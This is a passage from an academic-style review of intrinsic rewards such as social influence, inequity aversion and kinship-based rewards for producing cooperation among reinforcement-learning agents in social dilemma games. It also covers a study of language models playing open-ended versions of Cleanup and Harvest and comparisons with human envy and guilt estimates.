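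Consistency alone is weak evidence of communication. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple matrix games with a message channel. Some agents sent messages that carried information about what they would do next but had no effect on the other agent. Lowe and colleagues distinguish signalling, in which messages relate to what the sender sees or does, from listening, in which messages change the receiver's behaviour. They found that signalling could arise as a by-product of the task and the network's design. The same could happen in the influence experiments, where each agent's messages and movements come from the same underlying network.

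Instantaneous coordination measures listening, but a low score doesn't prove that agents ignored their messages. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a speaker that always announces its next action truthfully, in a game whose payoffs change at random every round. The listener uses each announcement to choose its best response. Averaged over many rounds, though, each response follows each announcement equally often, so the measure is zero.

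Looking only at moments of high influence creates the opposite problem. Influence already measures how much the message changed the listener's action, so coordination at those moments is hardly surprising. The comparison does show, however, that the same symbols tended to precede the same reactions.

Lowe and colleagues propose measuring listening directly by changing the message and calculating how the listener's action probabilities change. The social influence reward, which Jaques and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses nearly the same calculation. So in the message experiment, the reward was better evidence of listening than either of the other measures.

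Agents may also need help learning to listen. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) note that communication is hard to learn without centralized training, partly because speakers and listeners have to explore together. A symbol is useless to the speaker until a listener reacts to it, and the listener has no reason to react until the symbol means something. Eccles and colleagues added separate learning biases for signalling and listening. The influence reward gives the speaker a reason to look for symbols that get a reaction, but the listener still has to learn on its own that reacting is worthwhile.

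### Letting another agent out of a box

Jaques and colleagues checked the influence reward in a small game where one agent is trapped in a box. The other agent can eat apples outside or use a special action to open the box, and the apples never run out. After training, baseline agents never opened the box, while influence-seeking agents opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, so that both agents could eat.

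Opening the box, which can easily look like a rescue, earns an influence reward because it changes what the other agent does next. While the box is shut, no move leads to apples, so the trapped agent has little reason to prefer one move over another, but once the box is open, heading out is clearly best.

Suppose the trapped agent has five possible moves and takes each with probability 0.2. After the box opens, it heads out with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other moves with probability 0.05. If the influencer opens the box 10% of the time in this situation, the average chance of heading out is 0.26, and the average for each other move is 0.185. The influence of opening is

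0.8 × ln(0.8/0.26) + 4 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.185) = 0.899 − 0.262 = 0.637.

Now reverse the game. The other agent starts outside, and the influencer can shut it in. Before the box closes, the other agent heads for the apples with probability 0.8, and afterwards it takes all five moves equally often. If the influencer closes the box 10% of the time, the influence of closing is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.74) + 4 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.065) = −0.262 + 0.899 = 0.637.

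The influencer gets the same immediate reward for imprisoning the agent as for releasing it. Releasing it might still bring more reward over a whole episode, because an agent free to pursue apples has more reason to react to what the influencer does later.

The rescuer also gives up very little in the original test. Opening the box takes a moment that it could have spent eating, but the freed agent doesn't reduce its supply of apples. The baseline agents' refusal shows that they placed no value on the other agent's freedom. The influence-seeking agents' choice is harder to interpret because the helpful action was also the influential one.

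To separate influence from concern, the game would need actions that influence what the other agent does without changing how much it eats, or the reverse. The table gives four possibilities, with predictions for an agent that seeks immediate influence and for one concerned with how much the other agent eats.

| Available action | Effect on the other agent | Influence-seeking agent | Concerned agent |
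|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box | Moves differently and can eat | Acts | Acts |
| Shut the other agent in | Moves differently and can't eat | Acts | Refrains |
| Flash a light that makes it turn | Moves differently but eats no more | Acts | Indifferent |
| Feed it where it stands | Moves as before and eats more | Indifferent | Acts |

Feeding the trapped agent is the most informative of these tests. If an influence-seeking agent repeatedly gave up apples to feed another agent whose behaviour stayed the same, its reward formula could not easily explain why. Shutting the other agent in would show whether an influence-seeking agent does harm when it has no other way to have influence.

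A box that the influencer could both open and shut would also help distinguish concern from influence-seeking. A concerned agent would open it and leave it open, while an influence-seeking agent could gain from opening and shutting it at irregular intervals. This is because the influence reward is almost zero for a habit that the other agent's average behaviour already reflects. With the probabilities above, an agent that opened the box 90% of the time would have an influence of only 0.01 each time it did so, even though the other agent would benefit just as much from being free.

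## Whether the cooperation survives other algorithms, partners and unequal agents

Hughes et al. and Jaques et al. trained their agents with A3C, gave every agent the same reward for an apple, and tested each agent with the partners it had trained with. Later researchers changed these conditions, but most of them tested inequity aversion, so there is much less evidence about the influence reward.

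### Other learning algorithms

Much of the later work uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Like A3C, PPO trains an actor and a critic, but it learns several times from each batch of experience and limits how far one update can move the policy. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) used PPO to train agents in Cleanup and Harvest with and without intrinsic rewards. The proposed reward combined curiosity with empowerment, the family of rewards in which Jaques and colleagues place social influence. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards made a significant difference, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. Heemskerk limits both findings to untuned settings.

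That limit matters a lot because Jaques and colleagues tuned every type of agent, and a weight that suits one algorithm could easily be too large or too small for another. The failure in Harvest is also a problem, because an added reward has little chance to show an effect if the learner can't cope with the game at all. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, the open code to which Heemskerk contributed, doesn't settle the question. Its documentation includes a command for training inequity-averse agents with PPO, but it shows results only for untuned PPO and lists A3C as untested.

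*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) tested inequity aversion with PPO in four-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest from SocialJax, a suite built for fast training. In Cleanup, two agents always started near the orchard and two near the waste. Inequity-averse and selfish agents both failed to learn Cleanup effectively and learned only a little in Harvest.

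The inequity-averse agents divided their harvest more evenly than selfish agents in one of the two games. In Harvest, their equality score was 0.91, the highest of the seven methods tested, against 0.86 for selfish agents. In Cleanup, they scored 0.46, slightly below the selfish agents' 0.48.

One possible reason for the failure is that Kim and Sycara's printed formula compares the agents' rewards on the current step, without smoothing them over time. If only one of the four agents eats on a given step, it receives 1 − β, and each of the others loses α/3, or about 1.67 with α = 5, the value Hughes and colleagues favoured. If all four agents then take turns eating one apple each, every agent gains at most 1 and loses 5. They would all do better if no apples grew, so none of them has a reason to clean the river. With guilt alone, an apple is worth a little less, and cleaning is no more attractive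 than before. Kim and Sycara may have used smoothing and left it out of the printed formula, but if they didn't use it, they tested a different reward from the original.

They also averaged their results over only four training runs. If inequity aversion succeeded in two runs out of ten, as it did with Wei and colleagues' pairs in Cleanup, all four runs would fail about 41% of the time.

Kim and Sycara's own method changes the learning rule instead of the reward. Each agent works out one change to its policy that would raise its own return and another that would raise the group's average return. If the two conflict, the agent makes the change that would raise whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. For example, suppose an agent could raise its own return by changing two policy settings by (−1, 2), and the group's by changing them by (1, 0).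 If its own return is lower, it changes the settings by (0, 2). In Cleanup, agents trained this way earned about the same average reward as agents all trained on the group's return, and the worst-off agent did better. Kim and Sycara conclude that learning Cleanup requires using the group's reward, which inequity aversion does not use.

#### Pairs that valued both altruism and equality

Wei and colleagues used an algorithm much closer to A3C and still found little benefit from inequity aversion. They compared collective reward per step for pairs of agents, with the unreliable cleaning beam in Cleanup.

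| Reward used for training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.72 |

In Harvest, the inequity-averse pairs did worse than the selfish ones and were slightly less equal (0.93 against 0.99). Wei and colleagues describe these agents as comparing rewards from the previous step, so this study too may have tested the formula without smoothing.

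Their combined reward applies this formula to each agent's expected future return:

u = (0.3 × own^ρ + 0.7 × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. An agent then gets a reward of 14 for letting its partner have all of 20 apples and 10 for splitting them equally. With ρ = 0.2, the setting for Cleanup, the equal split still gives 10, but giving everything away gives about 3.4. The lower ρ therefore discourages the arrangement that Jaques and colleagues found with group rewards, in which some agents work and others eat.

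In Harvest, most of the improvement seems to have come from altruism rather than a preference for equality. When Wei and colleagues made agents weight their own reward less, the usual collapse in the harvest disappeared. Varying the equality parameter ρ between 1 and −1 in a group of five made no significant difference. Even a very strong preference for equality (ρ = −10) only made the collapse less severe.

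#### A success with tuned weights

Demir and colleagues had better results with an algorithm less like A3C. They used deep Q-networks (DQN), in which an agent estimates the future reward from each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. After they searched for good weights, their inequity-averse agents outperformed ordinary DQN learners in Harvest with ten equal agents, and in Coins. Their formula includes the smoothed reward.

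So inequity aversion can work without A3C, but the failures suggest that copying the formula into another learning program won't reliably produce cooperation. The best weights in Demir and colleagues' search were α = 3 and β = 0.05 in Harvest, but α = 0.05 and β = 0.1 in Coins. Even with the same algorithm, the best envy weight (α) was 60 times larger in Harvest than in Coins. A description of the drive would therefore have to include these weights as well as the formula.

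### Agents that earn different amounts

Demir and colleagues then tested unequal agents in a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Agents could knock one another out of play, as in the game by Perolat and colleagues. Ordinary learners overharvested, and the low earners were more aggressive.

With inequity aversion, the low earners, who made up half the group, stopped moving. The high earners collected the remaining apples and kept collecting them for longer. Their better sustainability doesn't show that they had learned restraint, because they also had fewer competitors.

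The formula treats a difference in reward per apple the same as a difference in greed. Suppose all ten agents behave identically and pick one apple every ten steps. With the published settings, including λ = 0.9, a steady difference in reward grows to about nine times its size in the smoothed rewards.

| | Low earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|
| Income from apples, per step | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average smoothed reward | 0.46 | 1.38 |
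| Penalty for the gap with the other type, per step | 1.53 | 0.03 |

The low earner's envy penalty is about thirty times its income, even though no one has taken more than an equal share of the apples. This ratio does not depend on how fast the agents pick. To catch up by picking more apples, the low earner would need three for every one that a high earner picks. The high earner has almost no reason to hold back, because β is much smaller than α.

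Demir and colleagues blame this heavy punishment for the low earners' standstill. But the size of the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because a low earner would still do better by eating. An extra apple gives it 0.5 at once and reduces its later envy penalties by about 7 in total. The low earners probably stand still because the penalty arrives at every step and depends largely on what five other agents are eating, which makes it hard for a DQN learner to detect the small effect of its own moves. If every action looks about equally bad, it may never learn that moving towards an apple is better than staying put.

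Demir and colleagues also tested another equality-based reward, from McKee and colleagues, in which each agent aims to earn as much as the average of the others. It went wrong in a different way. The low earners kept playing, but they aimed their beams at the high earners in particular, whether or not those agents were overharvesting, because knocking one out narrows the gap.

#### Comparing each agent with its own range

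A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why raw comparisons mislead when agents are unequal. One prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to that prisoner's sentence whatever the two choose. If the repeat offender betrays a loyal partner, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three, so comparing only the sentences makes the betrayer look like the victim.

Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's smoothed reward by the lowest and highest values that it has reached so far:

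rescaled e = (e − lowest e) / (highest e − lowest e)

The result is always between 0 and 1. A low earner and a high earner that pick apples in the same pattern now have the same score, so neither incurs a penalty for envy or guilt towards the other. In the prisoners' case, the traitor scores 1 and the betrayed partner scores 0.

The second change multiplies α and β by a number specific to each type of agent, so that agents with more effect on the environment have stronger social motives. In the unequal Harvest, the multiplier was 4 for low earners and 6 for high earners. The researchers chose these numbers by hand and suggest that agents could learn them in future.

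The last change removes agents' constant access to everyone's rewards. Each agent learns the current scores of the agents it can see. For those out of sight, it adopts the most recent estimate held by any agent in view, so estimates spread from agent to agent. Agents must still report their scores truthfully, but an apple eaten on the far side of the map no longer instantly changes every agent's penalty.

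With all three changes, both types of agent harvested actively, fired at each other less and earned more than under ordinary inequity aversion. The two types also no longer differed in how often they were out of play. The changes also helped in a version of Coins with unequal rewards. Selfish agents in that game took coins indiscriminately and averaged a return near zero. Ordinary inequity aversion brought some cooperation, but the high earner in particular struggled to learn it. With the revised reward, both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

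Demir and colleagues also tested unequal abilities by giving five of the ten Harvest agents a wider beam but the same reward scheme. Ordinary inequity aversion raised returns and reduced conflict but widened the difference between the two types of agent. The revised reward removed most of that difference.

These comparisons test the three changes together, so they don't show how much each one contributed. The revised agents also had an extra set of weights matched to their types, while the ordinary ones used weights checked in the equal games. A much smaller α might have kept the low earners moving without any other change.

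Rescaling can also hide real disadvantage. An agent that steadily gets fewer apples because stronger rivals crowd it out will also have a lower maximum, so much of its disadvantage disappears from the comparison. The rescaled reward cannot distinguish an agent that receives smaller rewards from one that others keep away from the food. This did little visible harm in Harvest and Coins, but Cleanup would be a harder test because some agents there may eat little because they are cleaning for everyone else.

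### Rewards that change for everyone

Rewarding agents differently causes problems because it changes how their rewards compare. A change that affects all agents equally should be less harmful. Doubling every reward also doubles the gaps between agents, while adding the same amount to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged.

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested such changes during training. In one version, the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2% of it. In other versions, they increased in jumps or rose and fell. The inequity-averse agents had the original weights, α = 5 and β = 0.05, and played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two or four agents, and Harvest with twelve. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times.

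Under changing rewards, inequity-averse agents never did better than ordinary learners in either version of Coins. They also failed to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the payoffs stayed fixed, so changing rewards can't be the main reason they fail in that game.

The payoffs that Altmann and colleagues list show what went wrong. In a single round, an agent that defects against a cooperator receives T − β(T − S) after guilt, so cooperating pays only if this is below R. That requires

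β > (T − R) / (T − S).

The table applies this condition to the Prisoner's Dilemma and to their estimates for two-player Coins and Harvest.

| Game | R | P | S | T | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Coins | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Harvest | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

A β of 0.05 is far too small in all three games unless smoothing strengthens it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner defects gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Envy makes matters worse, since an α of 5 lowers the −3 to −18. The agent then has a much stronger reason to defect, and this game has no beam for punishing its partner.

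Altmann and colleagues report that changing the rewards affected the inequity-averse agents in Coins. The formula doesn't explain this if the agents compared the changed rewards, because multiplying or shifting all the payoffs leaves the required β unchanged. The agents also trained on returns rescaled to a standard average and spread, which should have removed the effect of most of the changes. The cause may therefore be in how the program applied the penalty. The results are better evidence that fixed weights don't transfer between games than that inequity aversion depends on the scale of rewards.

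Neither Altmann and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues included the social influence reward in their comparisons.

### Unfamiliar partners

An agent may cooperate because it has adapted to four particular partners over millions of steps. Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo and others at DeepMind introduced in 2021, checks for this by testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train their own agents, called the focal population, on one of the suite's games. They then stop the training and place these agents among background agents, which the suite's designers trained separately. The score is the focal agents' average reward.

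In some tests, a few strangers join a majority of focal agents. For example, a group trained in Cleanup might have to cope with strangers that only eat. In other tests, one or more focal agents join an established group, so a single agent might join strangers that already keep the river clean.

There seem to be no published Melting Pot scores for agents with either of the two intrinsic rewards. Demir and colleagues built their games with Melting Pot's software, but they tested each agent in the group it had trained with.

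Such a test would be demanding because the intrinsic reward no longer affects learning once training stops, so an agent has only the habits it has already learned. A guilty agent that always trained with other cleaners may have learned to clean at certain moments, but not what to do if nobody else comes to the river. Free-riding strangers could exploit it throughout the test. An envious agent might do better in Harvest if it had learned to fine anyone who gets ahead, but the strangers would also need to have learned to back off when fined.

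Influence-seeking agents would face a further difficulty with new partners, because their influence depends on how their partners react. The Cleanup influencer that stepped right only when pursuing apples was informative to agents that had learned this pattern, but the same step might mean nothing to a stranger. Symbols in the message channel are even more arbitrary, so two groups could use different symbols for the same thing. An agent that models the others would also start with predictions learned from its previous partners.

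### Language models in open-ended versions of the games

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of adaptation by changing the rules of Cleanup and Harvest from one episode to the next. The players were eight large language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They had neither the inequity aversion reward nor the influence reward, and each was told that only the apples it ate itself would count towards its score. The results therefore show how capable agents handle the two dilemmas without the added rewards, and can't confirm or refute what Hughes and Jaques found.

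In the new Cleanup, players must combine two tools in the right order to make a cleaner, and different combinations work on different kinds of waste. There are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. In the new Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how fast it regrows. Five players share a map for five trials of up to 400 steps, and the hidden rules stay the same throughout. The players can't talk to one another, but each keeps notes from one trial to the next.

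The models learned many of the rules, and almost all did better in the second Cleanup trial than in the first, but none fully resolved either dilemma. Over the Cleanup trials, fewer players did the cleaning in nearly every team, which was partly a sensible division of labour. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning a lot and earning high returns, but teams of GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Some players wrote in their notes that they had decided to harvest because others would clean.

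In Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average return of 13.5 per player, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Its players realized they should wait for apples to regrow, and their orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model and all the players understood the problem, but they failed to cooperate because they didn't trust each other.

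Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one group. In Cleanup, where one player can clean the river for everyone, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after noticing that another player never did. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In Harvest, where one player's restraint mostly leaves apples for the others to take, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the apples ran out as early as they had for the weaker teams.

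The experiment came closest to adding a social motive by changing the instructions. To check that the games were still dilemmas, Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group, even if they earned less themselves, and told others to care only about their own score. Five caring players earned more than five selfish ones. In Harvest, however, a player always earned more by being selfish, no matter how many of the others cared. In Cleanup, a player earned more by caring when everyone else was selfish, because without its cleaning there would have been few apples for anyone.

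## How much of the result was built in by the designers

Guo and colleagues needed only a short instruction to tell a language model to care about the whole group, because the model had already learned what a group was. Similarly, the inequity aversion formula fits on one line because the program around it supplies everything its symbols refer to. A fair test of the simple-drives hypothesis has to count what the program supplies as well as the formula.

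### What the formulas take for granted

Both reward formulas add up terms over the other agents, so the program needs a list of them. The list is complete, never changes and leaves out the apples, walls and waste. To compute its reward, an agent therefore doesn't have to work out which coloured squares on the map are other agents, or whether one that has just appeared is the one that left ten steps ago. In the version by Wang and colleagues, an agent's own recent reward is always the first input, so the agent doesn't have to learn which input is its own either.

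The program also gives agents information that no animal could get. For inequity aversion, this is the other agents' smoothed rewards. An animal can see another one eating, but not how rewarding the other finds the food. Later researchers mostly kept the assumption that agents know what the others receive. Wei and colleagues kept it while replacing the formula with a very different one, and even the local version by Demir and colleagues starts from true scores. The basic influence reward uses action probabilities, which an animal couldn't observe either. Only the version with a model of other agents works without such information.

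Choosing the weights built in less than it might seem. Picking one setting out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, since 2 to the power 6.6 is about 100. Ten weights chosen that finely would take 66 bits, about as much as eight letters of plain computer text. But the best weights change from game to game. If a brain needed different weights for each kind of situation, it would also need a way to recognise the situation, and specifying that would take more information. Jaques and colleagues also had to tune a schedule, because they raised the weight on influence gradually during training. For agents with a model of the others, the best schedule in Harvest was more than five times as long as the best one in Cleanup.

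The mix of agents can also be described in a few bits, but it is a property of the group, so a description of one agent's drives cannot include it. A species has no designer to set the right mix. In Cleanup, guilt worked only when nearly every agent had it, while in Harvest one envious agent was enough.

The contribution of the games themselves is the hardest to measure. The games reward agents only for apples, so whatever raises the group's total looks like cooperation, and no agent has to work out another's goals. The helpful act is often a single action, such as firing the cleaning beam or opening the box. The games also include nobody outside the group whom its cooperation could hurt. Two companies that fix prices also raise their joint return, but at their customers' expense, and neither game could show whether a drive leads to that kind of cooperation.

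### Finding other people in a learned model

A newborn brain has no labelled inputs for other people's rewards. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2025) explains why this is a problem for his theory. In his account, the cortex learns an enormous, unlabelled model of the world. If an acquaintance called Rita implies that the listener is stupid, her remark is supposed to set off an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But the listener's ideas of Rita, politics and insults are patterns of activity in neurons that acquired their meaning after birth.

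Genes can't wire the right neurons to that circuit, because nothing in the genome indicates which neurons will come to represent Rita's opinion or another person's wellbeing. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection either, because it needs a signal that shows when a guess was right, and some innate mechanism has to produce that signal without understanding what Rita said.

Imprinting in geese suggests how a crude detector could get around the problem. A gosling learns to follow an object it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple image detector outside the learned model trains one output during those hours and then stops. The output then responds to the mother's appearance, although the genes contain no picture of her. Innate circuits can use this output because they are permanently connected to it. Carrying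 out even a short rule like "stay near mother" takes a detector, a dedicated output and a time window.

Byrnes thinks the brain relies largely on its learned model to detect other people's feelings. The patterns for "my stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlap, so watching someone else get punched produces a weak version of the signal for cringing. Innate circuits can detect that signal. But the brain must then distinguish it from the observer's expectation of being hit, and must prevent learning from erasing it, since the observer's own stomach is never hurt. Byrnes presents only rough ideas for how the brain might do both. He concedes that the whole problem might be a reason to reject the claim that the brain learns its model from scratch.

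This extra machinery might be small, in which case the hypothesis would still hold. The gridworld experiments can't show that it is small, because an inequity-averse agent starts with the labelled signals that the machinery is supposed to produce. The problem is easier for the influence reward, since movements are visible, but that reward doesn't refer to anyone's wellbeing.

An agent in Harvest can see another agent step onto an apple. Researchers could give it a simple detector for that event instead of the other agent's true rewards, let it learn the rest, and count the detector as part of the drive. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest, as a next step, replacing exact rewards with noisy or local signals, comparable to a smile or a frown.

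### Tuning as a second optimiser

The chosen weights contain little information, but how researchers chose them matters a lot. During a training run, each agent learns from its own reward. Between runs, the researchers change the weights and keep the settings that work best, as Jaques et al. and Hughes et al. both did. This search is a second optimiser, and it favours cooperation because success is usually measured by the group's total reward.

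Hughes and colleagues ruled out group rewards because these would assume the altruism they wanted to explain. But a search that selects the agents' rewards by group score still uses the group's total, even though no agent receives that total as a reward.

Tuning the reward weights doesn't make the results trivial. Jaques and colleagues tuned the baseline agents too, and those agents still did badly, so tuning leads to cooperation only if the reward contains something that can produce it. The experiments show that some weights make a group cooperate, but they don't show whether natural selection would arrive at such weights.

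Natural selection doesn't rank genes by the total success of everyone nearby. A gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense tends to disappear unless the benefits go to animals that carry copies of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in 1964, and Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, state it as

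r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient's reproductive success, c is the cost to the helper's, and r is how closely the two are related. The table applies the rule to an act with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

| What selection favours | Condition for helping to spread | Does this act spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual success only | Never, if helping has a cost | No |
| Success shared with cousins (r = 1/8) | b/8 > c | No |
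| Success shared with full siblings (r = 1/2) | b/2 > c | Yes |
| The group's total | b > c | Yes |

Tuning the weights by collective return gives the same selection condition as setting relatedness (r) to 1 for all five agents, as if they were identical twins.

Without this assumption, guilt could die out. A mutant that felt no guilt could stay in the orchard while the others cleaned, and would leave more offspring than they did. Envy might last longer. In a group of five, each fine lowers the envious agent's reward by 1 and the other four agents' rewards by an average of 12.5 each. If the five compete mainly with one another, the envious agent gains an advantage by fining.

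### Evolving the reward instead of writing it

Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce inequity aversion in learning agents. Wang and colleagues took up the question by evolving the intrinsic reward in Cleanup and Harvest. They replaced the formula with a small neural network, which takes the five agents' smoothed rewards and computes

u = v₁ × max(s₁ + b₁, 0) + v₂ × max(s₂ + b₂, 0).

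Here s₁ and s₂ are two different weighted sums of the smoothed rewards. Evolution sets 14 numbers in the network: ten weights in the sums, two constants (b₁ and b₂) and two output weights (v₁ and v₂). The network can represent a rough form of inequity aversion if one sum measures how far the agent is ahead of the average and the other measures how far it is behind. It can also represent many other preferences, including one for everyone's success.

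The program ran 500 games in parallel, each with five agents drawn from a population of 50. During the games, agents learned from apples, fines and the intrinsic reward together. On a slower timescale, the program copied the more successful agents with small random changes, judging success by extrinsic reward alone. The copies also inherited learned behaviour, which offspring in nature can't inherit genetically.

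Wang and colleagues varied who played with whom and whether each agent had its own reward network. In some runs, all five players in a game shared one network from a separate population. The researchers selected these networks by the group's total return, but still selected the players' policies by individual returns.

| Reward network | Choice of partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
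| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| One per agent | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high returns |
| Shared by all five | Random | About as high, and similar to hand-written inequity aversion |

Hamilton's rule helps explain the pattern. When agents with separate networks meet at random, a mutation that makes one of them more generous benefits four competitors that probably lack it. Grouping cooperators together sends more of the benefit to agents with similar mutations. When all five share a network, every player has the same reward weights, so relatedness (the r in Hamilton's rule) is 1 for those weights.

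The designers supplied a definition of cooperation in both successful arrangements. In Cleanup, the program grouped cooperators by counting how often each agent had cleaned in the last episode. In Harvest, it treated a return below the group's average as a sign of cooperation, although an agent that was bad at finding apples would also have a low return. The shared networks needed no such label, but the program selected them by group return. Wang and colleagues automated the researchers' search for weights, but cooperation still depended on what that search selected for.

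They suggest that a shared network could represent a cultural norm that spreads with the success of the groups that follow it. This is plausible for people, but it would weaken the simple-drives hypothesis. If culture sets the weights that make people cooperate, a list of innate drives leaves out part of the explanation.

The evolved rewards also differed from inequity aversion. In Cleanup, one output weight ended up near zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Such a reward is closer to a group reward than to guilt. In Harvest, the two output weights were large and had opposite signs, so the network could reward the group's harvest up to a point and penalise it beyond that. For example, suppose both parts of the network compute the group's recent harvest, s, but the second part responds only when s is above 20. With output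 weights of 1 and −2, the reward rises until s reaches 20 and then falls, which would encourage slow picking. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that Harvest needed the more complex reward to prevent overharvesting.

Agents with separate networks fined one another more in Harvest than agents with a shared network. This would fit the idea that individual selection favors envy over guilt, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

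The forward-looking version of the reward generally did worse and was less stable. Wang and colleagues think this is because agents had to learn to estimate their future rewards before this version became useful. An innate drive that depends on learned concepts could have the same problem early in life.

### Rewards based on kinship

Helping can evolve without a group score if it goes mainly to relatives. Taylor-Davies and colleagues simulated up to 2,500 agents on a 100-by-100 grid. The agents needed energy from plants to survive and reproduce, and each newborn received a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network. Agents did not learn during their lives, and the program never ranked them. An agent could give a neighbour a plant's worth of energy, losing as much as the neighbour gained.

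Agents evolved to feed their own young, and did so more often and more selectively in worlds where being fed added most to an infant's life expectancy. The designers had given every agent a signal that marked its own offspring. Removing this signal weakened both trends, but scattering newborns across the map weakened them more. Where the young stay close to their parents, the rule "feed a nearby infant" can partly replace "feed my child", and an animal needs much less information to follow it. However, the designers still gave the agents a signal that identified infants, and the agents evolved the feeding behaviour directly, without an innate reward to learn it from.

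Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, put kinship into the reward itself. Biologists use "inclusive fitness" for an organism's own success plus its effect on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Each of their agents has a string of artificial genes, and h is the share of positions at which two agents' genes match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's. Helping therefore changes its reward by

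h × b − c

which is positive exactly when Hamilton's rule holds with h in place of r.

In the main test, 64 agents, each with six genes, played Prisoner's Dilemmas against one another. They could tell opponents apart but couldn't see their opponents' genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose h was above c/b, and without the kinship term they all defected. In a second test, agents couldn't tell opponents apart, but they met relatives more often than non-relatives. Cooperation was again more common with the kinship term, especially when agents rarely met outsiders.

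These results show that the agents learned what their reward favoured, but not that evolution would create that reward, because the designers supplied both the relatedness scores and the other players' payoffs. The relatedness scores are also high, because each gene has two variants and two randomly chosen agents therefore match at about half their positions. If b is 3 and c is 1, an agent should help anyone who shares at least three genes with it, which includes 41 of the other 63. Biologists usually measure relatedness relative to the population average. On that scale, 20 of those 41 would count as unrelated, because they match the agent at exactly half the positions. Rosseau and colleagues plan to test their reward in a gridworld with births, deaths and scarce food, where helping one relative could mean neglecting another.

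*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) moves further from biology by replacing reproductive success with the rate at which agents complete tasks and basing relatedness on their tasks and goals. This may help coordinate machines, but it makes the choice of whom to help depend even more on the designers.

### Whether a selfish agent would want the reward

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection to intrinsic rewards. A self-interested agent pursues only the reward from the game, so it may have no reason to adopt another reward that changes its behaviour. They conclude that such rewards are unsuitable for groups of independent, self-interested agents. This applies to the orchard, where an agent that aimed only to eat apples would be unwise to take on guilt.

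Nobody chooses an innate drive. A baby doesn't weigh up whether hunger would serve its interests, and if guilt or compassion is innate, nobody weighs those up either. These drives are part of what a person wants from the start, so it makes little sense to ask whether they would appeal to someone who lacked them, and the simple-drives hypothesis doesn't require that they would.

But natural selection also tends to remove drives that leave an animal worse off, and Wang and colleagues' separate networks largely failed for that reason. The objection also still applies when different people own the agents. Each owner chooses a reward, and could earn more by sending a selfish agent into a group of agents that are penalized for getting more than others.

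Willis and colleagues propose that agents should instead agree in advance to share part of their game rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting gains a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. If each keeps a share s of its own reward and passes on the rest, defecting gains it only s, while cooperating brings back 3 × (1 − s). Cooperation pays when

3 × (1 − s) > s

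so each player can keep almost 75% of its reward. The method needs rewards that players can transfer and an agreement they can't break. It doesn't need either player to care about the other, because each cooperates to increase its own final payoff.

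## How the agents compare with people

Economists have used Fehr and Schmidt's formula for more than two decades to estimate people's envy and guilt from how they divide money. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α (envy) of 0.467 and an average β (guilt) of 0.331. The agents did best with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05.

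Fehr and Charness (2023) take their figures in *Social Preferences* from another version of the same meta-analysis. They separate dictator games from strategic games, in which the result depends on several people's choices.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | α divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
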